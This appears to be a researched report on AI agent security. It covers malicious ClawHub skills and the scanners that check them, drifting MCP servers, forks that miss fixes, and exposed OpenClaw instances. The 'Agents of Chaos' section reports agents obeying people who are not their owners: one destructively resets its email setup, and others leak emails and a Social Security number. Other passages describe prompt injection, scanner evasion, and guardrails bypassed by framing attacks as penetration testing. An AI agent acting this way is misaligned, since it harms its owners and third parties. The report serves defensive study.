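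On a phone, each app runs in its own sandbox, can't read other apps' files and needs permission to use the camera or contacts list. A skill normally has no such boundary. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, writes that because nothing isolates a skill from the agent's authority, installing one gives it complete control over the agent's identity. This slightly overstates the skill's control if the owner has restricted the agent's tools. But such restrictions usually apply to the whole agent, so if the owner lets the agent send mail for one skill, every other skill can send mail too.

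### Why the counts of malicious skills differ

At the start of February 2026, the security company Koi published an audit of ClawHub, *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026). According to the audit, researcher Oren Yomtov and his OpenClaw agent examined all 2,857 skills on the site and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from one campaign. Yomtov validated every finding. A typical malicious skill told the user to first install a "prerequisite" program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

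Bitdefender, another security company, used its own automated checker. Its *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* reports that around 17% of the skills it analysed in the first week of February were malicious. Its *Technical Advisory* reports almost 900 malicious skills, nearly 20% of the total, and traces malicious uploads to 14 accounts. By contrast, *ClawdPwned*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, checked 2,556 skills against a standard list of security risks for language models and found that only 49 were likely malicious.

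Two later studies used ClawHub's own automated labels. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) covers 26,502 skills, and Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, cover 67,453.

| Source | Date of the data | Skills | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | About 1 February | 2,857 | Malicious, checked by a person | 11.9% |
| Koi, update | 16 February | Over 10,700 | Malicious | 7.7% |
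| Bitdefender | First week of February | Not given | Malicious behaviour | About 17% |
| *ClawdPwned* | Not given | 2,556 | Likely malicious | 1.9% |
| *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* | By April | 26,502 | Suspicious or malicious labels | Over 30% |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 67,453 | Malicious label | 0.3% |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 67,453 | Suspicious label | 37.8% |

The date matters because a few accounts uploaded most of the malicious skills in bulk. Bitdefender found 354 from one account, so a snapshot taken shortly before such a burst, or after ClawHub had cleaned up, would contain far fewer. That could explain much of the gap between Koi and *ClawdPwned*, which examined collections of similar size. Koi's count more than doubled in two weeks, but the malicious share fell because the registry grew even faster. The May figure covers only skills that were still public, so it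 leaves out malicious skills that had already been removed.

Copies also inflate the counts. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories, 86% of which used the fake-prerequisite trick. After Yang and colleagues removed duplicates, 193 were left. Counting every copy is right for estimating how often users will encounter a malicious skill, but it exaggerates how many different attacks a scanner has to recognise.

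The definition makes the biggest difference to the figures, because counting skills that ClawHub labels "suspicious" along with the malicious ones raises the share from 0.3% to 38%. The "suspicious" label means that users should review a skill before trusting it. Koc and colleagues mention a genuine skill for controlling Roku televisions, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, that received the label because it didn't properly disclose some of the ways it could receive commands.

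In June 2026, Unit 42 reported on its search for skills that had got past ClawHub's scanning between February and May. It describes five such skills but doesn't give a rate. Two of them delivered password-stealing programs in much the same way as the February campaign, and one hid its malware in a file too large for many scanners to process.

The other two show that a skill can be harmful without containing malware. One posed as a financial adviser and told agents to recommend products through links that earned its author a commission. It fetched the product list from the author's server each time, so the author could change the advice after installation. The second had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in a scheme that let its operator buy a new token before everyone else. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts.

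### Other collections, and honest mistakes

Studies that confirm each malicious skill find low rates outside ClawHub too. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) narrowed 98,380 skills to 4,287 candidates and confirmed 157 (0.16% of the total) as malicious by observing their behaviour. Yang and colleagues later reviewed those 157 and agreed with the label for only 95. *MalSkills* (2026) searched about 150,000 skills in seven registries. Its detector flagged 620, and the researchers confirmed 400 (0.27% of the total) as malicious by hand. Of these, 262 had not been disclosed before and were in three registries that already had security checks.

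*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) examines the largest collection, 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. Individual scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of the skills. The researchers compared 2,887 skills that two scanners had both flagged with the software projects around them, and only 15 still looked suspicious. However, an attacker could build a convincing project as cover, and the comparison left out ClawHub, whose skills came without a surrounding project.

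Even at a rate of 0.3%, someone who installs 50 skills picked at random has about a 14% chance of including a malicious one.

Honest authors can also introduce vulnerabilities by mistake. Li and colleagues searched for these across ClawHub, reviewed 3,428 flagged cases by hand, and confirmed 315 skills in which text supplied by the agent could run as a command. Old dependencies were far more common but mattered less. About half of the skills whose dependencies the researchers could check used a version with a known flaw, but the agent's input could reach the faulty code in only 3% of those.

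They then ran 200 of the flagged skills with a live agent and planted an attacker's instructions in the material it read. The agent executed the planted command in 48.5% of cases, but almost always in its own command shell, before the skill started. The attack reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5%. Li and colleagues therefore recommend that the software running an agent stop passing skills' inputs through a shell. One framework team can make that change for every skill its users install, while fixing the skills would require hundreds of authors to act.

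### MCP servers that change after installation

Most measurements of MCP servers concern weaknesses rather than malicious code. Kraishan collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and scanned the source code of 14,353. The scanner reported a serious weakness in 11.1% of them, most often a server that accepted network connections without checking who was calling. But only 56% of a hand-checked sample of its findings were correct. After adjusting for the error rate of each type of finding, Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of the scanned servers have a serious weakness.

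An earlier study of 1,899 open-source servers, cited in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% and tool poisoning in 5.5%. In July 2026, Padilla audited 414 servers running on the public internet for *Exposed by Design* (2026) and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. Of these servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard way of controlling access, though some may be open on purpose because they only serve public data. Padilla also found that 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days, which leaves little time to review them.

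More worryingly, Kraishan found that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Many of these changes were probably improvements to the descriptions. But 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same registry name, and the protocol doesn't notify people who have already installed them. A developer who approved the invoice agent's ledger tool in March could be sending data to a different machine in June. A move to a new hosting company looks the same as a hostile takeover, and the registry can't help tell them apart because it keeps no record of what a server's tools do.

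### How ClawHub checks skills

ClawHub's early rules did little to stop attackers. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. After the February campaign, ClawHub began sending skills to VirusTotal, a Google service that combines the results of many antivirus programs. VirusTotal also has an AI model read each skill's instructions and scripts and summarise what the skill actually does, regardless of its description (VirusTotal, 2026).

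ClawHub added tools from NVIDIA in June. OpenClaw describes the process for each new version of a skill:

1. ClawHub's own rules look for dangerous patterns in the code and text.
2. VirusTotal looks for known malware.
3. NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks for hidden instructions, excessive powers and behaviour that doesn't match the description.
4. An AI agent called ClawScan weighs these results with the skill's origin and moderation history. It gives a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious.
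5. ClawHub publishes a skill card that lists who published the skill, what it can do and what ClawScan found.

The cards should help careful users. Signing them would let other software check who issued them, but this was still only a proposal in Koc and colleagues' paper.

The scanners rarely agree. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan classified as malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. Some disagreement is reasonable because the scanners check for different things. These figures don't show which scanner is right, and neither do ClawScan's verdicts, because ClawScan receives the scanners' results before classifying a skill.

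Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. These are some of the results, using the language model that gave each scanner its best overall score:

| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter, a community tool | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 13.9% | 8.5% |
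| ClawHub's own rules, without a language model | 92.6% | 0% |

These figures may overstate how well the scanners work, because researchers had written most of the malicious samples and the scanners tended to do worse on skills from real registries. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared the verdicts displayed on ClawHub with human judgments of 180 skills. The best scanner caught 61% of the skills that people would flag, and the worst caught 22%. But the human reviewers flagged anything that deserved a closer look, which is a broader category than malware and harder to detect.

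### What false alarms cost

Even an accurate scanner produces many false alarms when most skills are harmless. Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills, of which 5% are malicious, and its scanner catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. The second column shows the same scanner when only 0.3% are malicious:

| | 5% malicious | 0.3% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 500 | 30 |
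| Caught | 450 | 27 |
| Missed | 50 | 3 |
| Harmless but flagged | 475 | about 499 |
| All flagged | 925 | about 526 |
| Share of flagged skills that are harmless | 51% | 95% |

The scanner is equally good in both cases. As a registry gets cleaner, false alarms come to make up nearly all the warnings, so users have more reason to ignore them.

OpenClaw's experience suggests that authors bear much of this burden. In one month its team closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues. OpenClaw reports that around 460 of them, about two-thirds, were appeals from authors whose work had wrongly received the automated "suspicious" flag. This count excludes authors who never noticed the flag or who gave up and published elsewhere.

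Many false alarms happen because useful skills do some of the same things as malicious ones. A skill that connects to an outside service has to read a secret key and send it over the network. Sending the key to the service that issued it is an ordinary login, but sending it anywhere else may be theft. In Yang and colleagues' test, a scanner blocked a phone-call skill for an ordinary login. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for researchers, reports the same problem. One scan reported at least one critical finding in 11 of the library's skills, and 8 of those 11 declared such a key in their headers.

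### Scanning, curation or separate permissions

A registry keeps the most contributors if it lets anyone publish skills and scans them. ClawHub had 17,130 authors in March, and probably few of them would have waited weeks for approval. Scanning is also cheap. At Yang and colleagues' prices, running skill-vetter on all 67,453 skills in Koc and colleagues' collection would cost about $80 with the cheapest model they tested and about $34,000 with the most expensive. The most expensive model also raised more false alarms than the cheapest.

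But a clean scan is weak evidence that a skill is safe. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June a security firm's harmless test skill passed several scanners and, by the firm's own account, reached 26,000 agents. *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) describes a malicious skill that still displayed three passed audits on the site skills.sh in late November.

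Skills can also change after a scan. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who cloned skills and added malicious code later. ClawHub reduces this risk by hosting the files itself and scanning each new version. Skills.sh downloads skills from their authors' GitHub repositories, so whoever takes over a repository controls the skill. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 121 skills on skills.sh and a similar site pointed to seven abandoned repositories whose names an attacker could have claimed.

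A curated list, where a person approves each skill, would be safer but would take a lot of labour. Li and colleagues took about two person-months to review 3,428 flagged cases, roughly 1,700 per person per month. Xiong and Zhang count 26,229 skills created in March 2026 that were still listed in June. At Li and colleagues' pace, checking each of these once within a month would have taken about 15 full-time reviewers. At $200,000 a year each, 15 reviewers would cost $3 million a year, more than the likely pay of the OpenClaw Foundation's first ten employees. Reading a whole skill may also take longer than judging one flagged case.

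The registry could review only popular skills. The most-downloaded tenth of ClawHub received 47% of downloads, and one reviewer could check those 6,500 or so skills in about four months. The other 53% of downloads would remain unprotected, and new authors might struggle to get noticed. The ClawHavoc attackers also inflated their download counts, so the registry couldn't rely on those counts to choose what to review.

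If nobody pays for public review of add-ons, companies can sell review to their own customers. Anthropic began scanning add-ons for its Claude products in August, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which requires at least 20 seats, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026). Everyone else has to read the code themselves, though a ten-person firm may well be the customer least able to do so.

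Giving each skill its own permissions would limit the damage from skills that reviewers and scanners miss. *ClawdPwned* recommends making each skill list the permissions it needs and requiring confirmation for each action. The invoice-naming skill could then access one folder but not the network, so its upload "for validation" would fail even if no scanner had noticed it. OpenClaw's security representative, Jamieson O'Reilly, wants to treat skills like mobile apps, but the plans reported by Infosecurity Magazine concentrate on reviews, supply-chain checks and transparency. These resemble an app store's checks more than the sandbox that limits what a bad app can do once it is on a phone.

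Sandboxing a skill is harder than sandboxing an app because once the framework has loaded two skills into the same conversation, it can't reliably tell which one led the model to request a tool call. A malicious skill without network access could instruct the model to use another skill's network access. To prevent this, the framework would have to run each skill in a separate agent with its own tools and pass only limited results between agents. That would be slower and would break skills designed to work together. Even then, a skill that legitimately needs the mailbox could misuse it, and a skill could give bad advice without any unusual permission, as the dishonest financial adviser did.

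Skill authors would also have to declare what powers their skills need. Xiong and Zhang's detector found 153,986 signs of powers such as running commands or reading passwords, and only 450 came from a formal declaration in the skill. A framework could deny all powers to skills that don't declare any. Active authors would quickly add declarations, but many abandoned skills that still work would be disabled.

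Separate permissions still look like the best use of additional safety funding. A framework team would do most of the work once, whereas reviewers have to start again with every new version. Separate permissions also protect users from skills that honest authors wrote badly. Scanning remains worthwhile because it costs little, and human reviewers could then concentrate on popular skills that request access to mail, money or passwords.

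## What happens when many developers modify the same agent

A framework's permission checks protect people only if whoever sets up or modifies the agent leaves them in place. Developers and owners can change an agent in four main ways:

| Change | How safeguards disappear | Do upstream fixes still arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | The owner turns off approval prompts or the sandbox, or gives more people access | Yes, when the owner installs an update |
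| Plug-in | New code acts without going through the usual checks or logs | Yes for the framework, but only the plug-in's author can fix the plug-in |
| Fork | A developer removes or breaks any of these controls in the code | Only when someone merges them into the fork |
| Commercial product | The vendor relaxes or replaces controls, and customers may not be able to tell | When the vendor releases them |

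Settings are the easiest part of an agent to change and to restore. But loosening one control can weaken another. For example, an agent with unrestricted command-line access may be able to delete its own logs. Updates fix bugs in the code, but they usually won't restore a safeguard that the owner turned off.

A plug-in can add safeguards as well as remove them. An OpenClaw user who plugs in OpenAI's Codex to run the loop also gets Codex's controls, including a check on individual actions. However, *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that every part of an agent like OpenClaw runs with the user's full privileges, so nothing inside the agent limits the damage from a fault in one part. If a plug-in for the invoice agent saved files with its own code, it could write outside the permitted folder without triggering a prompt or leaving a log entry.

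### OpenClaw's descendants

According to *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, more than 50 forks, rewrites and imitations of OpenClaw appeared within three months of its breakthrough. The most prominent early community projects were new programs, not modified copies. tl;dr sec's *Securing OpenClaw, Top 10 Web Hacking Techniques of 2025*, an issue of a security newsletter, lists three:

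- NanoClaw runs agents in containers, which are closed-off environments with their own files.
- nanobot has about 4,000 lines of code in its core, compared with more than 430,000 in OpenClaw at the time.
- IronClaw isolates untrusted tools and attaches passwords outside them, so that the tools never see the passwords.

One person can read 4,000 lines of code in a few days, but nobody could read all of OpenClaw that quickly. A rewrite also starts without OpenClaw's coding errors. But its developers can't simply merge OpenClaw's fixes, and if they copied a mistake in the design, they have to notice and correct it themselves.

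Two of the best-known commercial descendants add controls. NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw together with NVIDIA's own open models and OpenShell, a secure environment for running the agent. Because NemoClaw uses OpenClaw itself, it can probably adopt fixes more easily than a heavily modified fork can. Microsoft Scout gives each agent its own identity, which should let a company limit and trace the agent's actions separately from those of the employee it works for. The descriptions of both products come from OpenClaw, which counts both companies as partners, so they are weak evidence of how well the controls work.

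Other products may have made the agent less safe. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ran 205 attack tests on OpenClaw and five commercial products based on it, not including NVIDIA's or Microsoft's. The clearest comparison is between OpenClaw and Moonshot AI's KimiClaw, because both used the same model, Kimi K2.5. Attempts to get from one computer to others on the network succeeded 8% of the time with OpenClaw and 67% with KimiClaw. For attempts to fetch outside tools for an attack, the rates were 14% and 57%.

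The exact percentages fit 1 success in 12 tests versus 8 in 12, and 1 in 7 versus 4 in 7. The second gap could easily be chance, but the first is less likely to be. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to KimiClaw's more permissive software, though they didn't test which change was responsible.

KimiClaw's web page also has its own safeguard, which blocks messages containing certain sensitive terms, such as the location of a system's account file. A request for "a list of everyone with an account on this machine" would probably still get through, because it doesn't name the file.

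Hosted products do have an advantage in patching, because the vendor can update every customer at once. Tencent, which makes QClaw, another of the five products, also has a direct channel for sharing vulnerability information with OpenClaw.

### Fixes that don't reach the copies

No study appears to have measured how long forks of agent frameworks take to receive security fixes. The nearest evidence is about software forks in general.

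*Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with 5.8 million forks of 2,000 popular projects. Only 3,820 were recently active, had at least ten stars and contained at least 100 changes of their own. At that rate, about 50 of OpenClaw's 81,000 forks would qualify.

The researchers then measured how long 33,767 changes took to get from being written to reaching the last fork that adopted them. Half took about three days or less, but a tenth took more than 50. Waiting for forks to pull in the change accounted for 73% of the total time. These figures leave out changes that forks never adopted, so they understate the problem.

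Fixes made in one fork can also fail to reach related projects. Zhu and colleagues checked 153 cases in which a fork had made a security-related change that another project in the same family seemed to lack. In 83 of them, they confirmed that the other project was potentially still vulnerable.

Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025), in *Did You Forkget It?*, traced known flaws into 2.2 million forks. They then read the code in 195 cases where a popular fork seemed to lack the fix for a serious flaw, and confirmed that the fix was missing in 135. This result measures how accurate their method is, not how many forks are vulnerable, and 100 of the 195 cases came from a single fork. A missing fix also doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw.

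Of the 13 maintainers' replies, nine confirmed the flaw. The team behind Sony's version of Linux for its phones fixed its flaws within days, but most of those who replied said they lacked the resources. Telling maintainers about a missing fix is therefore often not enough.

For agents, the closest example is a small MCP server that Anthropic published to show developers how to connect an agent to a database. Anthropic clearly labelled it as an example not meant for real use. Trend Micro, a security company, found that attackers could insert their own database commands into it. Anthropic had archived the project in May 2025, but people had already forked or copied it more than 5,000 times. Anthropic planned no fix, so anyone who used the server despite the label has to repair their own copy.

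Many imitations of OpenClaw also seem to have become inactive within weeks. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen et al., 2026) examined 688 AI infrastructure projects, including 53 agent projects started in February 2026. Thirty-six of those 53 closely resembled OpenClaw. Developers had last updated 428 of the 688 projects (62%) in March, but only six of these were OpenClaw-like.

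An old copy of OpenClaw lacks many security fixes. Some of the 535 advisories that the project published in early 2026 will apply to it, though others concern code it never contained. Copying individual fixes is also risky, because a fix may be incomplete. In January 2026, OpenClaw fixed a flaw that let attackers take over an agent when its owner clicked a malicious link. SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Security Issues Continue as SecureClaw Open Source Tool Debuts* reports that researchers soon found the fix incomplete and that OpenClaw had to release another. A developer who copied only the first fix would still have had a vulnerable fork.

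Some security improvements never appear in an advisory. OpenClaw has begun replacing stored passwords with references so that the passwords don't end up in prompts and logs. A fork made before that change would keep the old behaviour, and vulnerability scanners might not report it.

Forks have one security advantage. If an attacker publishes a malicious release of the original project, as happened to LiteLLM, a fork with its own releases is unaffected unless someone merges the malicious code into it.

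### Agents that anyone can reach

People who run the official version can also leave themselves exposed. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, according to *OpenClaw in the Wild* by Censys, a company that scans the internet. Owners who want to reach their agent from elsewhere should use an encrypted tunnel, but many put its control page directly on the internet. Censys found 21,639 such instances on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier.

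*OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz's analysis for the security company Bitsight, reports more than 30,000 OpenClaw instances between 27 January and 8 February. SecurityScorecard, another security company, found 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that SecurityScorecard's count had passed 135,000 by 12 February. A Censys count for 31 March was lower, at 63,070, according to longform.social. The companies used different methods, so part of the rise and fall may reflect how they counted.

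Each entry in these counts is an agent's control page that a stranger can reach, but not necessarily get into. Most of the pages that Censys found still required an access token. The counts also don't distinguish an agent with access to a company's mailbox from one with access only to an empty test machine.

Some of the exposed agents were open to attack. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed control pages in January. The researcher could read credentials for connected applications from OpenClaw's configuration file and gain full control of the container by sending instructions through the chat.

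Infosecurity Magazine reports SecurityScorecard's estimate of the share of exposed agents that were vulnerable as 63%, while SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%. The company may have used different dates or definitions. Slow updating was clearly part of the problem, since HEAL Security reports that 78% of the exposed instances were still running versions from before the January fixes. Most of these owners had probably not modified the code, so they could have got the fixes just by updating.

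The scans also miss agents that are vulnerable but not exposed. According to Techzine, the malicious-link attack worked even on an agent that accepted connections only from its own computer, because the owner's browser was running on that computer and could connect to the agent. A company that scans its network and finds no exposed agents may still have a vulnerable one on an employee's laptop.

### The "Agents of Chaos" dispute

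The results of the best-known test of OpenClaw agents depended heavily on how the researchers had set up the agents. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, memory and unrestricted access to the command line, and talked to their owners and other people on Discord, a chat service.

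In one case, Natalie Shapira, who did not own the agent Ash, told it a secret and then asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup. It asked Shapira twice to confirm, when it should have asked its owner, and then went ahead. Ash lost access to its email, but the message stayed on the email provider's server.

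Another researcher claimed to be in a hurry and got Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. An agent called Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number but revealed it when asked for the whole email. Someone also planted a link in one agent's memory that led to an editable list of rules, and the agent passed the link on to another agent.

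The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to forge the sender of an email, and another refused to alter stored messages, despite repeated attempts to persuade them. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that agents can fail in the ways they describe, for which one example is enough. They didn't try to estimate how often such failures happen.

Steinberger objected on OpenClaw's blog that the researchers had disabled the guardrails, given the agents broad powers and used no sandboxing, and then written as if this were what users get "out of the box". He also pointed to OpenClaw's trust model, which assumes one trusted person per agent.

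He is right about the settings. The first version of the paper disclosed the unrestricted access but didn't make clear that this differed from OpenClaw's defaults. In a later version, Shapira and colleagues added the words "in contrast to the default settings". They also acknowledged that they hadn't followed OpenClaw's security recommendations, and described their setup as "a homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system".

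His point about sandboxing needs a qualification. Running each agent on its own virtual machine kept it away from the researchers' personal computers but did not protect the agent's own mailbox, where much of the damage occurred.

Stricter settings would have prevented some of the failures, but not necessarily all. Ash probably couldn't have reset its email without command-line access. But an agent can leak an email if it can just read a mailbox and reply to an outsider, and a sandbox that allows both won't prevent the leak.

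OpenClaw's advice is to keep outsiders away from the agent, which is hard when the agent's job is to read email. The invoice agent has one owner, but any supplier, or anyone pretending to be one, can email it. The study therefore shows little about how OpenClaw behaves with its default settings, but it is much better evidence that the assumption of one trusted user is hard to maintain.

### Who is at fault?

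Shapira and colleagues write that the person who made the request, the agent, its owner, the framework's developers or the company that trained the model could be to blame for the lost email setup. They do not settle the question, but they use "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions, which rules out blaming the agent alone.

The people who set up the agents in their own experiment bear most of the responsibility, because they deliberately removed safeguards and went against written advice. Responsibility is less clear when the owner doesn't know what has changed. Suppose a consultant sets up the invoice agent, turns off the approval prompts because they slow down the demonstration, and adds three employees to the chat. The firm's owner has never heard of OpenClaw's trust model. The consultant bears most of the blame, having known about the prompts and been able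 to leave them on easily.

The framework's developers still have some responsibility for misuse they can foresee. OpenClaw connects to chat services that people use in groups, so it was foreseeable that someone would put an agent in a group chat. Its guidelines warn against this, but the software doesn't prevent it. Many users never read the guidelines, so an on-screen warning when they add a second person would reach far more of them.

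But stricter defaults also have drawbacks. Steinberger writes that most of OpenClaw's security work addresses threats from multiple users, which most owners never face, and that some of it removed features for people who run the agent on a single machine. If the project blocked every risky setting, some users would move to a fork without the blocks, where fixes arrive later or not at all.

A reasonable rule is that whoever breaks one of the original design's assumptions should replace the safeguards that depended on it. For example, a company that sells an OpenClaw-based agent to teams should add separate identities and permissions for each member. The company charges for the product and knows who will use it, whereas OpenClaw's maintainers may not know the product exists.

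### One framework or four?

Having many different agents could make it less likely that one flaw affects everybody. Suppose each framework has a 10% chance per year of a grave flaw that attackers exploit against all its users. If everyone uses the same framework, there is a 10% chance that everyone is hit. If users are split evenly among four independent frameworks, the chance that at least one group is hit is

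1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%,

and the chance that all four are hit in the same year is

0.1⁴ = 0.01%.

Diversity makes a failure that affects every user a thousand times less likely, but it makes at least one failure more than three times as likely. Either way, an average of 10% of users are affected in a year.

Splitting users across frameworks is worthwhile if a total failure would be much worse than several partial ones. That seems likely, because when one framework fails, people can switch to another, and experts elsewhere are free to help. But a company that connects all four frameworks to the same mailbox loses this benefit and raises its chance of a break-in to 34%, because an attacker needs only one way in.

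The calculation also assumes that each of the four frameworks is as well maintained as a single one would be. If splitting the maintainers among four projects doubled each project's risk of failure to 20%, the chance of at least one failure would rise to 59%, and the average share of users affected would double.

A shared dependency undoes most of the benefit. Suppose all four frameworks use the same model gateway, which has a 5% chance per year of a grave flaw that affects all of them. To keep each framework's total risk at 10%, let the chance of a flaw in its own code be about 5.3%. The chance that everyone is hit is then

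0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053⁴ ≈ 5%.

| | One framework | Four independent frameworks | Four with a shared dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one group is hit | 10% | 34% | 23% |
| Everyone is hit | 10% | 0.01% | 5% |
| Average share of users hit | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With the shared gateway, a total failure is about 500 times as likely as with four independent frameworks. Real frameworks share such packages, as the LiteLLM attack showed, and tend to call the same few models. Forks add even less diversity because they start with the same code, so a flaw that predates the fork affects both projects until each fixes it.

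Separately written programs can contain the same mistake. Dong and colleagues found 11 vulnerabilities in seven projects that let an attacker choose which web address a program fetched. The projects had different code but needed the same feature, and their developers had overlooked the same danger. The many rewrites of OpenClaw may likewise share some of its design flaws, even when they use a different programming language.

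Sharing can still be the better choice if the shared component is good enough. Suppose four teams could each write their own sandbox with a 10% yearly chance of a serious flaw, or all adopt a carefully reviewed one with a 1% chance. The shared sandbox would cut the average proportion of users affected from 10% to 1%, but raise the chance that everyone is affected from 0.01% to 1%. For most users that is a good trade, as long as someone keeps paying for the review.

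## Deliberate misuse and the argument over openness

Owners who turn off safeguards to save time usually mean no harm, but other people misuse agent frameworks deliberately. In 2026, many of them used free frameworks made for penetration testing, in which a company has somebody attack its own systems to find weak points. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI among them. CISA has responded to numerous incidents involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations.

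### What a framework adds to a model

A model on its own can explain an attack or write malicious code, but a person then has to run each step, read the result and decide what to try next. A framework takes over most of that work. It gives an attacker four main things:

- Persistence. The framework saves targets, stolen passwords and progress, so an attack can continue for days. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group whose agents picked up each session where the last one had stopped.
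- Ready connections to scanning and testing tools, which the attacker would otherwise have to install and learn.
- Parallel agents, which let one person attack several targets at once.
- A choice of models. An attacker whom one provider bans can switch to another, or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider watching.

ARTEX has no model of its own and works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and others. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attacker-controlled copies mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, which were capable and cheap and showed no noticeable guardrails when the attacker described the work as penetration testing. So an attacker may not need to run a model on their own hardware to avoid refusals.

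### Documented attacks

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out cyberattacks with little human involvement. Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, describes the system as a combination of Claude Code, MCP servers and open-source testing tools. Claude Code is Anthropic's product, so the open software supplied the connections and the testing tools. Anthropic could investigate because the group was using its model.

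By September 2026 this way of working had spread to criminals and lone activists, some of whom used public frameworks such as PentAGI. One French-speaking activist targeted European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic reports that the public frameworks supplied much of the structure for running the agents. But the activist also used Claude to develop a new way of breaking into websites, so not all 14 break-ins can be attributed to PentAGI.

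The best evidence of what a framework does during an attack comes from Microsoft's investigation of a break-in at an internet provider, which Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) summarises. The attacker used CyberStrikeAI. Within seven minutes of the first command Microsoft recovered, the operation was searching subscriber records, and by 13 minutes it had spread to three more servers. It corrected its own failed requests, and when the victim's network blocked its outgoing connections, it found another route within minutes. The recovered commands show this directly, but not how long the attacker had prepared or how often a person stepped in.

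The evidence about ARTEX is less detailed. The FBI links it to thefts of some 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions, but that figure doesn't measure how much ARTEX contributed to the thefts. The FBI's first alert also described an attack on ConnectWise's backup service that "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. In the version that Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced six days later, the attack instead "resulted in attempted sign-ins", which may not have harmed those customers.

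There is less evidence that open frameworks matter for fraud or mass manipulation. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed and on open-source MCP servers. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites, with at least 8,913 articles, to a French advertising agency that used Claude to write the articles. Most of them attracted few readers. Anthropic mentions no open agent framework in its account, and the agency may not have needed one, because rewriting news in a fixed format is a simple task.

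### Testing the marginal risk of ARTEX

These cases show that attackers use open frameworks, but not how much less harm they would do without them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a test for this. They designed it for open-weight models, but it suits frameworks too. In simplified form,

marginal risk = harm with the open tool − harm with the best alternative,

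with both harms measured after defences have had their effect. The test has six steps, applied here to ARTEX:

1. Identify the threat. Suppose a small criminal group with little skill uses ARTEX to break into organisations through neglected systems, such as an old supplier portal, and steals personal data.
2. Estimate the risk that already existed. Criminals did this before ARTEX, with stolen passwords and free tools such as Metasploit. According to CISA, the new frameworks don't change attackers' techniques or the flaws they exploit. They increase the speed and scale of attacks.
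3. Consider the existing defences. Prompt updates, strong login checks and narrow permissions also work against ARTEX. The FBI reports that security software blocked some of its attempts to spread through a victim's network.
4. Look for evidence of extra harm. Some ARTEX attacks went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and the FBI believes that people with minimal expertise can now run complex attacks.
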